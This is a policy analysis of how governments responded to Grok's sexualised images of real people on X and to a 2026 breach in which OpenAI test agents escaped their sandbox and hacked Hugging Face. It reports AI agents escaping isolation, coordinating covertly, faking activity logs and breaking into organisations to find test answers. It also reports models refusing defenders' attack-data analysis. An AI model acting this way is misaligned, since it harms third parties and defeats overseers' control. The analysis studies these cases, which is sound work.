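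California's law deterred people who had deceived nobody. Rickert told the court that AB 2655 had kept her from reposting the Harris parody even before it took effect, though as a plaintiff she had reason to stress this. South Korea's ban on viewing risks punishing people who did not know what they were opening. A parliamentary committee had limited the offence to people who knew what they were watching, but the full assembly deleted that wording the next day because critics feared that suspects would deny knowing. Prosecutors must still prove intent under the general criminal law, but a teenager who opens a file in a group chat now depends on police and judges to apply that rule carefully.

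## Grok's sexualised images, January 2026

South Korean police had to find people who traded sexual deepfakes in private Telegram groups, but around New Year 2026 similar images began appearing publicly on X. When a user wrote a short request under someone's photograph, xAI's chatbot Grok, which was built into X, would post a version showing the person undressed or in a sexual pose. Officials on four continents responded within two weeks, nearly all under existing laws.

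### From the first reports to 14 January

*Tracking Regulator Responses to the Grok 'Undressing' Controversy* (Hendrix and Jahangir, 2026), a log of official reactions, reports that Australia's eSafety Commissioner had been receiving complaints about Grok's sexualised images since late 2025. On 2 January prosecutors in Paris confirmed that they would investigate, after complaints from French lawmakers. The next day Reuters reported that Grok was producing sexualised images of women and children in large numbers. The same day, India's technology ministry sent X a notice accusing it of neglecting its duties under the Information Technology Act and the 2021 rules, and demanding a report on how it would stop people from using Grok this way. By 8 January officials thought X's first reply inadequate.

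On 5 January a spokesperson for the European Commission called the images illegal and "appalling". The same day Ofcom, Britain's broadcasting and online safety regulator, contacted X and gave it until 9 January to explain itself (Ofcom, 2026). On 8 January the Commission ordered X to keep all its internal documents about Grok until the end of the year, which preserved evidence for a possible case but did not stop the images. X answered Ofcom by the deadline, and on 9 January it limited Grok's image tool on the platform to paying subscribers.

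On 10 January, Indonesia became the first country to block Grok, and it summoned X's executives. Malaysia restricted access the next day and said it would keep the restriction until X and xAI had effective safeguards, particularly for images of women and children. Like Italy's order against ChatGPT, Malaysia's restriction came with conditions for lifting it. Ofcom opened a formal investigation into X on 12 January, and Malaysia announced legal action against X and xAI on 13 January.

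On 14 January X announced that Grok would no longer edit images of real people to put them in revealing clothing such as bikinis. California Governor Newsom called that day for an investigation of xAI, and Attorney General Bonta opened one. Malaysia restored access to Grok on 23 January, and Indonesia did so conditionally on 1 February.

Nobody can say which government got X to act. In *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes?*, the law firm CMS credits mounting pressure from several regulators at once. Three US senators also applied pressure, writing to Apple and Google on 9 January to ask them to enforce their app store terms. Removal from the stores would probably have hurt X more than a block in one country.

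Officials also disagreed about whom to blame. Unlike his colleagues, Ireland's communications minister, Patrick O'Donovan, held users responsible rather than X. Malaysia's regulator first promised to investigate the people who had made the images, then turned to the companies a few days later. Users were partly responsible because they chose the victims, but xAI had let Grok carry out their requests. xAI could block all such requests by changing one system, while prosecutors would have had to pursue users one by one.

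### How many images Grok made

Two estimates of how many sexualised images Grok had posted circulated in January. The New York Times reviewed Grok's posts and conservatively estimated that at least 41 per cent of the images, or 1.8 million, sexualised women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group that X sued in 2023, used a random sample of 20,000 images and a statistical model to estimate a total of just over 3 million, or 65 per cent. Greens/EFA's *DSA European Commission opens investigation against Grok*, a statement from the Green group in the European Parliament, gives both figures.

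The newspaper's count and CCDH's are closer than they look. The Decoder's *European Commission opens new investigation into X over Grok* notes that the newspaper counted only women and covered nine days. CCDH also counted men and children, and covered eleven days. Both percentages imply that Grok posted between 4 and 5 million images in total.

The number of images of children is much less certain. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, cites CCDH's work for a figure of at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse. That is about one image in 200, so the estimate rests on roughly a hundred sampled images. CCDH counted sexualised images of children, which is a wider category than the legal one for child sexual abuse images. eSafety reviewed some of the Australian complaints as possible child exploitation and found that none of those met the legal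 threshold.

CCDH's total works out at about 190 sexualised images a minute. At that rate, Grok would have made more than a million in the four days Ofcom gave X to reply. Four days is quick for a regulator, but no ordinary procedure could have kept up with the rate at which Grok made these images.

### Britain's Online Safety Act

The Online Safety Act 2023 regulates services on which users share content with each other. These services must assess the risk that users will see illegal content, and assess it again before making a significant change. They must take proportionate measures to keep users from seeing "priority" illegal content, which includes child sexual abuse material and intimate images shared without consent, and must remove it swiftly once they know about it. Ofcom judges whether a company's systems are good enough but, unlike Australia's eSafety, doesn't order companies to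 take down particular posts.

If X broke these duties, Ofcom can fine it up to £18 million or 10 per cent of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. For serious and continuing breaches, Ofcom can also ask a court for "business disruption measures". The court can order payment firms and advertisers to stop serving a site, or internet providers to block it in Britain. The court can make an interim order before Ofcom has finished investigating.

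Ofcom did not ask for an interim order over Grok. To get one, it must show that the company is probably breaking a duty and that the harm is too severe to wait for the investigation to end. X announced its restriction two days after Ofcom opened the case, which made it harder to argue that the breach was continuing. Ofcom was also reluctant, and its 3 February update described a block as a significant intervention with consequences for freedom of expression and said the law set a high bar (Ofcom, 2026).

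The same update exposed a gap in the Act, which doesn't cover chatbots that only talk to one user at a time, don't search the web and can't make pornography. Ofcom could therefore investigate the images that Grok posted on X, but not the making of illegal images in xAI's separate Grok app. Ofcom was still considering whether xAI had broken the rules on age checks for pornography. The Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, opened its own investigation into X and xAI that day, and its powers don't depend on users sharing anything.

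The technology secretary, Liz Kendall, said on 12 January that the public "will not accept any delay", according to Roch Valley Radio's *Ofcom investigating X*. Ofcom sent X legally binding requests for information the following week. Ofcom's freedom-of-information reply, *Enforcement action against X (Twitter) under the Online Safety Act* (2026), confirmed that by 4 February it had issued no notice accusing X or xAI of a breach. In February and March, Ofcom's researchers tested X and Grok from accounts they controlled, according to Digital Policy Alert's timeline of the case.

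Ofcom had still not reached a decision by 14 October, nine months after opening the case. Its case page, *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), reports that it has narrowed the investigation to illegal content. Some accounts without age checks had been able to see pornography on X, but this was unrelated to the Grok reports, and X fixed it when Ofcom raised it. Ofcom has dropped that part of the case for now without making a finding. It must still issue a provisional decision and hear X's answer before making a final one.

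Meanwhile Ofcom made more progress through negotiation. In May it accepted promises from X to review reports of illegal hate and terrorist content faster, and X met its first targets, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026). Ofcom still had serious concerns about X's handling of this material. The same article mentions Reuters tests in which Grok still produced sexualised images of people after being told that they had not consented, so X's January restriction had not solved the problem.

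### Ofcom's request for faster powers

On 6 October Oliver Griffiths, who runs Ofcom's online safety work, wrote to a House of Lords committee that had asked how Parliament could strengthen the court orders. He explains in the letter, *Online Safety Act* (Griffiths, 2026), that proving a company is "likely" to be in breach, as an interim order requires, takes about as much evidence as a full order. An interim order therefore saves little time.

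Griffiths proposes a lower threshold, under which Ofcom could apply for an order once it had grounds to suspect a breach, if the matter was urgent and the public faced a risk of serious harm. He would also drop the requirement that a breach be continuing, because a site can block British users when Ofcom investigates and let them back in later. He wants it made clear that one order can be extended to mirror sites without another hearing, and he wants Ofcom to be able to seek orders against companies that don't pay their fines.

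By October, Ofcom had imposed 31 fines on 11 providers, worth more than £7 million. Two providers had paid a total of £135,000, less than 2 per cent of that amount. Most of the fined providers were small companies based abroad. Ofcom expects larger companies to pay more reliably because they are more likely to have British assets that bailiffs can seize.

Even with these changes, the process would go through a court, which Griffiths concedes is not especially fast. He therefore suggests that the committee consider a new power for Ofcom to require interim action from a company in urgent cases, and he leaves the limits and safeguards to Parliament.

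In January, a power for Ofcom to give orders directly would have helped much more than a lower threshold for going to court. Ofcom had grounds to suspect X by 12 January at the latest. With the lower threshold, it might have reached a court a day or two before X restricted Grok, but a judge would have needed time to hear both sides, as the Australian court did over the Wakeley video. Ofcom could have used the direct power on about 5 January, when Grok was producing the most images. The objection is that Ofcom would be restricting a large platform on suspicion, and much of the restricted material might turn out to be lawful. An order to disable one image tool carries less of that risk than an order to block X.

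Neither idea would cover chatbots. Under an urgent order to X, people could still have made the same images in the Grok app.

### The Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) makes the Commission the regulator of the largest platforms. These companies must assess the risks of their services every year, and again before adding a feature likely to have a critical effect on those risks. heise's *Sexual deepfakes from Grok on X* reported that X had added Grok without such an assessment. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual reports mentioned Grok, and that one rated the spread of child sexual abuse material a "low risk item". A missing report is easier to prove than a failure to prevent harm, so this part of the Commission's case looks strong.

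The European Commission opened that case on 26 January. According to its announcement, *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026), it will examine whether X assessed and reduced the risks of Grok, including the spread of illegal sexual images. Once the case opened, national regulators could no longer enforce the DSA on these points, according to IT-Online's reprint of the full announcement. The speed of DSA enforcement on them therefore depended on the Commission.

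Article 70 of the act lets the Commission order interim measures without going to court, which Ofcom cannot do. The Commission can use this power when a risk of serious damage to users makes the matter urgent and a first look at the evidence shows a breach. An order must run for a set period, which the Commission may renew, according to the text reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 4 (Art. 49 — 88)*. Under *Recital 142* of the act, the measures are meant to prevent harm that a final decision would come too late to undo.

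The Commission can use Article 70 only in a case that might end in a finding of breach, and it opened its Grok case twelve days after X's announcement. By then, heise reported, the Commission saw no need for immediate action because X had repeatedly adjusted its filters. It kept the option open "in the absence of meaningful adjustments to the X service" (Law Society Gazette, *X faces probe over Grok roll-out in EU*, 2026). The later Reuters tests might have shown that this condition was met, but the Commission doesn't appear to have ordered anything.

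The DSA also has a crisis mechanism, in Article 36, but Article 70 was the better tool. Under Article 36, the Commission can require the largest platforms to assess how they are contributing to a crisis and to take measures for up to three months, if the board of national regulators recommends it. The act defines a crisis as extraordinary circumstances that seriously threaten public security or public health in the EU or a large part of it. Its drafters had wars, terrorist attacks and pandemics in mind, and sexual abuse by chatbot fits that definition poorly, however many people it harms. Even in a crisis, the platform chooses which measures to take.

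A briefing for the European Parliament's January debate, *Tackling AI deepfakes and sexual exploitation on social media* (2026), predicted that members would demand faster enforcement. At a hearing on 26 January, they urged the Commission to use its full powers (Andrews, *MEPs press European Commission for clarity on legality of deepfake apps*). The case was still undecided on 3 December. Vergnolle thinks it will show whether the DSA can work, because few kinds of content are as plainly illegal as this. She also notes that the US government has been pressing Europe to enforce the act less. That pressure may partly explain the delay, though Ofcom's case has moved no faster.

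French prosecutors searched X's Paris offices on 3 February as part of a wider criminal inquiry. Vergnolle cites a March report in Le Monde that the prosecutors suspect Musk of encouraging the controversy to raise X's value. Canada's privacy commissioner extended an existing investigation of X to xAI on 15 January. Solomon, Canada's AI minister, said the government was not considering a ban.

### New rules on intimate images

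Britain's fastest new rule came from a law that Parliament had already passed. A 2025 act made it a crime to create an intimate image of an adult without consent, or to ask for one, but ministers did not bring the offence into force until 6 February, five weeks after the scandal broke. Before then, British law punished people for sharing such an image, but not for making one in private and keeping it.

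The government had also announced in December 2025 that it would outlaw nudification tools, which are built to undress people in photographs, and in January it promised to do so through a crime bill already before Parliament. Ofcom had acted against these services only indirectly, for example by fining one for poor age checks. In September 2026 Ofcom addressed the spread of intimate images with measures for the platforms it regulates. It had proposed in 2025 that platforms use digital fingerprints to find such images. That method limits copying, as it did with the Christchurch video, but it can't recognise a picture Grok has just made.

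The EU's ban took longer. On 19 November 2025, before the scandal, the Commission proposed a package to simplify its digital laws, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act*. Parliament added a ban on nudification tools to one part of it. According to ComplexDiscovery's *EU rewrites the AI Act's clock and bans nudification tools* (2026), the resulting law, published on 24 July, also gives companies up to 16 more months to meet the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems. As with Sarbanes-Oxley, lawmakers could use an existing bill, though this one had been written to relax regulation.

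The ban applied from 2 December 2026. It forbids selling AI systems meant for making sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, and using a system to make such images. It also covers general tools sold without reasonable safety measures against this use, according to Law Society Gazette's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps*. This is the part that could apply to Grok. In March, members of Parliament wanted to exempt only systems with "effective" measures, according to European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act*. "Reasonable" is probably an easier standard to meet, and a company could argue that Grok's leaky filters met it.

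Fines can reach €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover. The European Commission's *EU ban on AI 'nudification' apps starts to apply* reported that, on the ban's first day, the Commission asked Google, Apple and Meta how they keep such apps off their services. The Commission also published draft guidelines on the ban and invited comments until 8 January 2027, so companies must obey the ban for at least five weeks without final guidance.

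Mantzarlis (2026) reports in *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* that nine of the ten most visited nudification sites were still available in Germany and Italy that same morning. People in the EU had visited the ten sites 6.3 million times in October. To avoid undressing a real person, the testers uploaded a realistic picture of someone who doesn't exist. No site refused the picture because of its content, eight began undressing the figure without payment, and six displayed a nude result free. A first-day test can't show how well regulators will enforce the ban, but it shows that these sites' safeguards were little more than a box for users to tick. Regulators will have the same problem as the testers, because checking whether a site will undress real people means uploading a picture of one. Mantzarlis suggests letting regulators use photographs that volunteers have donated for the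 purpose.

Vergnolle doubts that Europe needed a new ban when the Commission had not enforced existing rules. This criticism is fair for X, because the DSA already required the risk assessment that might have stopped Grok's launch in that form. It is weaker for the nudification sites, which are far too small for the Commission to supervise under the DSA.

The US Congress had passed a relevant law before the scandal. The TAKE IT DOWN Act, signed on 19 May 2025, made it a federal crime to publish intimate images of a person without consent, including AI-made ones. It also requires platforms to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown, and to make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission enforces this duty. Congress gave platforms a year to prepare, so the duty began on 19 May 2026, four months after X restricted Grok. In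 January 2026, when only the criminal part was in force, Senator Ted Cruz, who sponsored the act, called the Grok images a clear violation of it.

If the duty to remove reported images within 48 hours had applied, it would have helped individual victims more than it slowed Grok. Someone has to find and report each image, and Grok could have made another half a million before the platform's deadline.

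### Dates and tests

Wide publicity came on 2–3 January 2026 everywhere, so the table gives the other three dates for each government.

| Government | First official act | First binding measure | First enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | 3 January (notice) | 3 January (the same notice) | 3 January (the same notice) |
| Indonesia | By 10 January | 10 January (block) | 10 January (block) |
| Malaysia | Early January (statement of concern) | 11 January (restriction) | 11 January (restriction) |
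| European Union | 5 January (public statement) | 8 January (order to keep documents); 2 December (nudification ban) | 8 January (order to keep documents) |
| United Kingdom | 5 January (contact with X) | Week of 19 January (information requests); 6 February (new offence) | Week of 19 January (information requests) |
| France | 2 January (investigation confirmed) | 3 February (search) | 3 February (search) |
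| California | 14 January (investigation) | None known | None known |

Most of the early binding measures produced or preserved information. Only Indonesia and Malaysia restricted the tool itself before X did.

Their blocks addressed the cause only within their borders. Images of Indonesian women could still be made abroad, and people in both countries could reach Grok through virtual private networks. X's own restriction did more because it applied to Grok itself, but the Reuters tests showed that some images still got through. The EU's ban addresses the cause most directly, since it applies to developers, deployers and dedicated sites.

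Indonesia and Malaysia lifted their temporary blocks within about three weeks. There is no British or European decision yet, so nobody can say whether one would survive in court. Ofcom defends its pace by saying that a fair process makes decisions that "stick". But Italy's fine against OpenAI collapsed despite a long investigation, so a slow process doesn't guarantee a lasting decision.

Ofcom has often fined small sites but collected little from them. Neither Ofcom nor the Commission has yet fined X over Grok. In the EU, much of the work against nudification sites will fall to national authorities that have had their new powers for only a few days.

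The blocks cut off everyone who used Grok for other things, but only briefly, and other chatbots were available. Blocking X in Britain would have silenced far more people who had done nothing wrong, which is the best reason for Ofcom's caution. But the delay also harmed the women and children whose pictures Grok altered in the first week of January. None of these laws protected them until after the images were public, and no regulator has counted them.

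## The Hugging Face breach of July 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing some of its models' hacking ability when they got out of their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. Nobody had told the models to attack another company, whereas Grok's users had chosen whom to undress in images. California's law on reporting serious AI incidents had been in force for six months, but state officials decided that it did not cover the breach. What they knew about the breach came from OpenAI's voluntary disclosure.

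### What happened

OpenAI ran the test in a "sandbox", an environment with no direct route to the internet. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, the company had switched off the filters that normally stop its models from carrying out cyberattacks, to see their full ability. The models reached the internet despite the sandbox, reasoned that Hugging Face might store the answers to the test, and broke in to look for them.

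In its technical report, OpenAI attributes much of the activity to a research model used only internally, and the rest to GPT-5.6 Sol. It calls the models' actions unintended. Many copies of the models were running at once as agents, programs in which a model takes a series of actions by itself, and the agents left messages for one another. Mission Local reported that about 1,200 agents found where the others left messages, and about 700 joined the attack.

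Hugging Face detected the intrusion and stopped it without knowing whose agents were responsible. It announced the attack on 16 July. OpenAI then traced the attack to its own test and said so on 21 July, calling it an "unprecedented cyber incident", according to ABC7 San Francisco's *OpenAI says its AI technology acted on its own* (2026). OpenAI has found no sign that the models took its customers' data or gained broad access to the data of Hugging Face's customers.

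OpenAI gave few details at first. On 23 July its president, Greg Brockman, avoided reporters' questions because the company was still investigating, according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026). OpenAI's later technical report describes two earlier warnings. In May, agents had communicated with one another in ways OpenAI did not expect, and in early July their activity caused an outage.

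OpenAI also let two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, investigate. Their report covers only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July. At OpenAI's request, they agreed not to examine how well its safeguards had worked or how well it had investigated and fixed the problem. Outsiders therefore know much more about what the agents did than about how the company responded to the warnings.

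### The incidents that followed

OpenAI's announcement led other companies to check their own records. The table lists the incidents that became public by the end of September, based on KQED, Mission Local and Ortutay (2026), in *A timeline of developments in AI safety*.

| Made public | Company | Incident | Who revealed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 July | OpenAI | Another unreleased model left its sandbox and posted on GitHub | OpenAI |
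| 30 July | Anthropic | Models broke into three organisations during tests | Anthropic |
| 5 August | Meta | A model hacked another company during a test | Meta |
| 4 September | OpenAI | Agents hijacked a German website in May | Reuters |
| 18 September | Google | Gemini hacked three companies in May | Google, after questions from The Wall Street Journal |
| 24 September | OpenAI | An agent got into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurer, in June | Australia's prime minister |
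| 25 September | OpenAI | Agents used US government websites in unexpected ways, and a hack of an Education Department site failed | OpenAI; the research lab Transluce |

Anthropic found its three cases by reviewing more than 141,000 test runs after OpenAI's announcement. The later cases took much longer to become public. Fourteen weeks passed between the intrusion into the Australian portal and its disclosure, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained that OpenAI had taken too long. The portal held only aggregate figures, and the government said no personal information was exposed. Dempsey, in *AI security incidents accelerate global regulatory response*, cites an estimate that companies have reported tens of thousands of incidents of similar misbehaviour, most of them presumably minor.

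### What California's law obliges companies to report

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect on 1 January 2026, applies to developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) within 15 days of discovering it, according to the statute's text on Counsel Stack, a legal database. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

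The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis written for legislators, sets out four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Someone gains access to a frontier model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, or alters or copies them without permission, and death or bodily injury results.
- Harm results from a "catastrophic risk" that has come true.
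- A developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior".

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident.

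The clause on loss of control could not apply because the breach injured nobody, and no one has suggested that it caused close to $1 billion in damage. The clause on deception comes closest, because METR found that the agents had faked parts of their own activity logs. The law's exclusion for evaluations is narrower than KQED and Mission Local describe. OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking, so a lawyer could argue that the test was not meant to elicit faked logs. The state would still have to show that the deception materially increased the risk of a catastrophe.

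Cal OES says the breach was not reportable. Jonathan Snow, who runs the office's homeland security division, told legislators on 10 August that it "did not meet the threshold", according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026). He didn't say which part of the definition the breach failed to meet. At the same hearing, John Lindsay, who works on security at OpenAI, declined to give the incident a legal classification until the company had finished its investigation. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reported that the Anthropic and Meta incidents had not triggered the law either.

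The gap came partly from late changes to the bill. Shortly before the final votes in September 2025, legislators tried to answer opponents' objections by limiting some kinds of critical safety incident to those that actually cause harm, dropping a requirement for independent audits, and cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Requiring actual harm spares companies from reporting trivial events, but it also excludes near misses, when a warning is most useful.

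State senator Scott Wiener wrote SB 53 and the earlier bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024. In July he told KQED that he still thought SB 53 was strong. By September he had told Mission Local that the vetoed bill would have covered the breach. Wiener was running for Congress on his record on AI, so he had a reason to make that claim. The vetoed bill would also have required annual outside audits, which might have revealed the warnings in May.

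### What officials learned

Nobody has said publicly whether Cal OES received a report about the breach. When Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan asked Snow whether any reports had reached the office's online portal, he answered that the state was working with OpenAI and Anthropic, and then said that OpenAI's incident fell below the threshold. Earlier in the hearing, she had said it was unclear whether any company was complying with SB 53.

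Snow acknowledged that the state's knowledge of the recent incidents came from voluntary public disclosure. He told legislators that OpenAI had seen similar behaviour in the weeks before the attack, but OpenAI staff had discussed the agents' message boards at a security conference days earlier, so he may have learned this from the press. The public record doesn't show that SB 53 gave officials any information about the breach that newspapers didn't have. Bauer-Kahan thought the companies' voluntary accounts were probably more useful than the reports the law would produce.

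A report on the breach itself might have added little, because OpenAI announced it five days after Hugging Face did, probably well within the 15 days. Officials would have gained more from hearing about the warning in May. As in the Tumbler Ridge case, the company had relevant information weeks or months before the harm, and no American law is known to have required it to share that information.

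SB 53 also requires companies with revenue above $500 million to send Cal OES summaries of how they assess the catastrophic risks of models they use internally, normally every three months. Developers submit these through the same confidential portal as incident reports, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. No one outside the office can check whether OpenAI's summaries mentioned the agents' behaviour, because the summaries and incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law. From January 2027 Cal OES must publish an annual report on incidents, but only with anonymised and aggregated information.

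OpenAI told Bloomberg that it had communicated with law enforcement and other authorities about the breach, but what it told them is not public. It also disclosed the breach to the European Union's AI Office. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that the EU's AI Act required this disclosure but may not cover future incidents. European regulators may therefore have had information that California did not.

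### Requests and orders

The first official step came on 3 August, when 15 state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI asking it to preserve its records of the incident, according to Dempsey. They said the company "may have violated State and federal law", including laws on consumer protection and data privacy. The letter did not itself compel OpenAI to do anything, although destroying evidence after receiving it would have been risky.

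The first known order was a subpoena, a demand for documents that a court can enforce, which Alabama's attorney general issued on 20 August. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation in early September and issued a subpoena on 30 September. By then he was looking into several incidents and whether the wider industry was complying with Californian law.

The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, began an inquiry in the summer. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) reported in mid-October that the commission had confirmed subpoenas to both companies, which reportedly sought documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month the commission demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding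 AI safety probe* (2026).

Members of Congress also demanded records from OpenAI, "to little avail" according to a September report in Mission Local. A letter from individual members has no legal force, but a committee can issue a subpoena. Leathley (2026) reported in *California lawmakers call for 'comprehensive' slate of AI safeguards and regulations* that California legislators questioned AI company executives at another hearing in late October.

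These investigators relied on consumer protection and privacy law partly because computer crime law fits the breach badly. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, told KQED that a foreign state that did the same would probably have broken the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. But that act punishes intentional access, and as Snow told legislators, no human directed these intrusions. At the August hearing, Bauer-Kahan asked the two companies who should be liable. Neither witness answered directly, and both referred her to colleagues or to later discussions.

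These official acts required companies to preserve or hand over evidence, as most of the early orders over Grok did, but none required a company to change how it tests models.

### What the companies did themselves

The companies made the practical changes. After the breach, OpenAI stopped the tests involved, shut off the research model and redesigned its testing environment. In August it said that Astra, a model in development, might be able to carry out sophisticated cyberattacks by itself, and it paused some internal work on Astra until it had stronger security. On 26 September it paused training of its most advanced models. Ortutay reported that two days later it delayed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because its researchers had raised safety concerns.

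Anthropic stopped running tests with open internet access. Kyla Guru, who works on cyber threats there, told the Assembly that the company was adding monitoring before it resumed them. It also notified the three organisations and asked an outside group to review the incidents. The public doesn't know the names of the three organisations.

No regulator ordered these steps, but the companies took them under pressure. OpenAI paused training the day after it revealed that its agents had used government websites, when several states were already investigating it. More than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies had signed a letter calling for slower development. A voluntary pause can start much faster than an official one, but the company decides when it ends, and outsiders cannot check whether the problem is gone.

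On 21 August OpenAI called on California to extend SB 53, a law it had lobbied against a year earlier. It wanted the law to require companies to monitor models during training and evaluation for serious incidents such as break-ins, and to meet stronger cybersecurity standards throughout development. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, reported one expert's view that the request might also protect OpenAI's lead, since smaller competitors would find such rules harder to afford. OpenAI said its own safeguards had come at "great cost" and delayed its research. Having paid for those safeguards, OpenAI has good reason to want its rivals to pay for similar ones, but the proposed rules may still be sensible.

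### Poor security or loss of control

Some critics of the industry blamed the breach on ordinary security lapses by the companies, while others feared that AI agents were starting to escape human control. Two days after OpenAI's disclosure, Nathan Hamiel of the security firm Kudelski urged people to put the breach in perspective in *Some Thoughts on the OpenAI/HuggingFace Incident* (2026). But Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* argued that few people seemed ready to acknowledge the breach's implications. Its author disclosed that his fiancé works at Anthropic.

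The Anthropic and Meta incidents look mostly like poor security. Guru said an outside contractor had left its test environment connected to the internet, while Claude, Anthropic's model, had been told it had no access. The organisations Claude broke into had names very similar to the fictional ones in the test. Meta blamed a "misconfiguration" by Irregular, the start-up that also ran the Google tests. One contractor's mistake can lead to incidents at several companies.

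OpenAI's case is harder to explain that way. Its models found their own way out of an environment the company had deliberately isolated, and they coordinated and hid some of what they did. Lindsay told legislators that whether a company has lost control depends on several factors, including whether the model is pursuing its assigned objective and whether humans could contain it. The models were still trying to pass OpenAI's test, which counts against calling this a loss of control. But Hugging Face stopped the intrusion before OpenAI had traced it, which suggests that OpenAI was not containing its models. OpenAI's technical report draws separate lessons for security and for alignment, the work of making a model pursue what its developers intend, so the company seems to accept both explanations.

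The cause of the breach affects which rules would help. If the cause was poor security, lawmakers could require developers and their contractors to isolate tests, monitor them and have outsiders check the test environment. This would resemble Japan's requirement that exchanges keep customers' coins offline. If the cause was the models' own behaviour, better isolation might only delay the next escape, and regulators would have to look at how companies train models. Representative Ro Khanna blames reinforcement learning, in which developers train a model by rewarding success, and wants a federal institute to regulate it.

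SB 53 addresses neither diagnosis well. It requires large developers to publish how they protect unreleased models from theft, but it sets no standard for isolating test environments. Its clause on losing control of a model applies only once someone is hurt. The monitoring that OpenAI asked for would help in both cases, since it could reveal a faulty test environment or a model behaving in ways its developer did not intend.

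### Dates and tests

OpenAI's announcement on 21 July made the breach widely known, so the table gives the other three dates for each authority.

| Authority | First official act | First binding measure | First enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 state attorneys general, jointly | 3 August (letter) | None | None |
| Alabama | By 20 August | 20 August (subpoena) | 20 August (the same subpoena) |
| California | 10 August (hearing) | 30 September (subpoena) | 30 September (the same subpoena) |
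| Federal Trade Commission | Summer 2026 (inquiry) | By mid-October (subpoenas) | By mid-October (the same subpoenas) |

The first known binding measure took 30 days, about twice as long as Ofcom needed to send X binding questions over Grok. California took ten weeks. It is where OpenAI has its headquarters, and it is the only one of these governments with a frontier AI law in force. The subpoenas could establish the cause of the breach, but only the companies' own changes address it, and only at the companies that made them.

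It is too early to say how the investigations will fare in court. A spokesperson for Newsom told Mission Local that SB 53 "was designed to be updated". The law requires the state's technology department to recommend changes every year, starting by January 2027, but only to the definitions of a frontier model and of the developers subject to the law. Nothing requires anyone to reconsider the definition of a critical safety incident, which excluded the breach. The annual review may still matter for one of Anthropic's three incidents, because that incident involved a model below the frontier threshold. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a study of how California should implement the law, includes fuller reporting of serious incidents among the state's remaining tasks.

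No company is known to have filed an incident report under SB 53, and no authority is known to have penalised a company for failing to file. After the breach, Cal OES briefed the developers on their reporting duties, which suggests it wasn't confident they understood them.

The subpoenas put little burden on anyone but the companies. Stricter safeguards could do more harm, including to the victims of an attack. Nate Gleason of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a government research centre, told the Assembly that when Hugging Face tried to analyse the intrusion, the leading American models refused to process the attack data because their safety filters treated it as dangerous. He said Hugging Face finished the work with a Chinese model that it could run itself.

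## Emergency shutdown powers for frontier AI

After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI voluntarily stopped the tests involved. Congress had never passed a law letting officials order a developer to shut down a dangerous model. California's governor and members of both parties in Congress now want officials to have that power. The underlying idea, that developers should be able to shut down their models quickly, was already two years old, and the governor had vetoed a bill containing it.

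### California's change of mind

SB 1047, which the California Legislature passed in August 2024, covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations at a cost above $100 million. The bill required developers of these models to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" promptly and to state in writing when they would do so. A full shutdown meant halting training, the model itself and any modified versions the developer still controlled. Companies that rented out enough computing power to train such a model had to be able to cut off customers' access to that computing power. Developers also had to consider whether a shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure, such as the power grid.

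The bill left the decision to shut down a model to its developer. The attorney general could sue a company for breaking the law and ask a court for an injunction, but no official could order a shutdown directly.

Newsom vetoed the bill that September. In his veto message, he wrote that regulation must be based on "empirical evidence and science" and complained that the bill applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions", according to R Street Institute's *California's AI Contradiction*. The academics he then asked for advice avoided the subject of shutdowns. SB 53, the law that followed in 2025, doesn't require developers to be able to shut a model down.

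Newsom returned to the idea on 18 September 2026, 59 days after OpenAI admitted responsibility for the breach. Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, reported that his executive order gave two state agencies until 16 November to recommend changes to the law, including on requiring a "kill switch", bringing in outside safety evaluators and widening the list of incidents that companies must report. Public alarm had grown that month after a researcher resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could "kill all humans".

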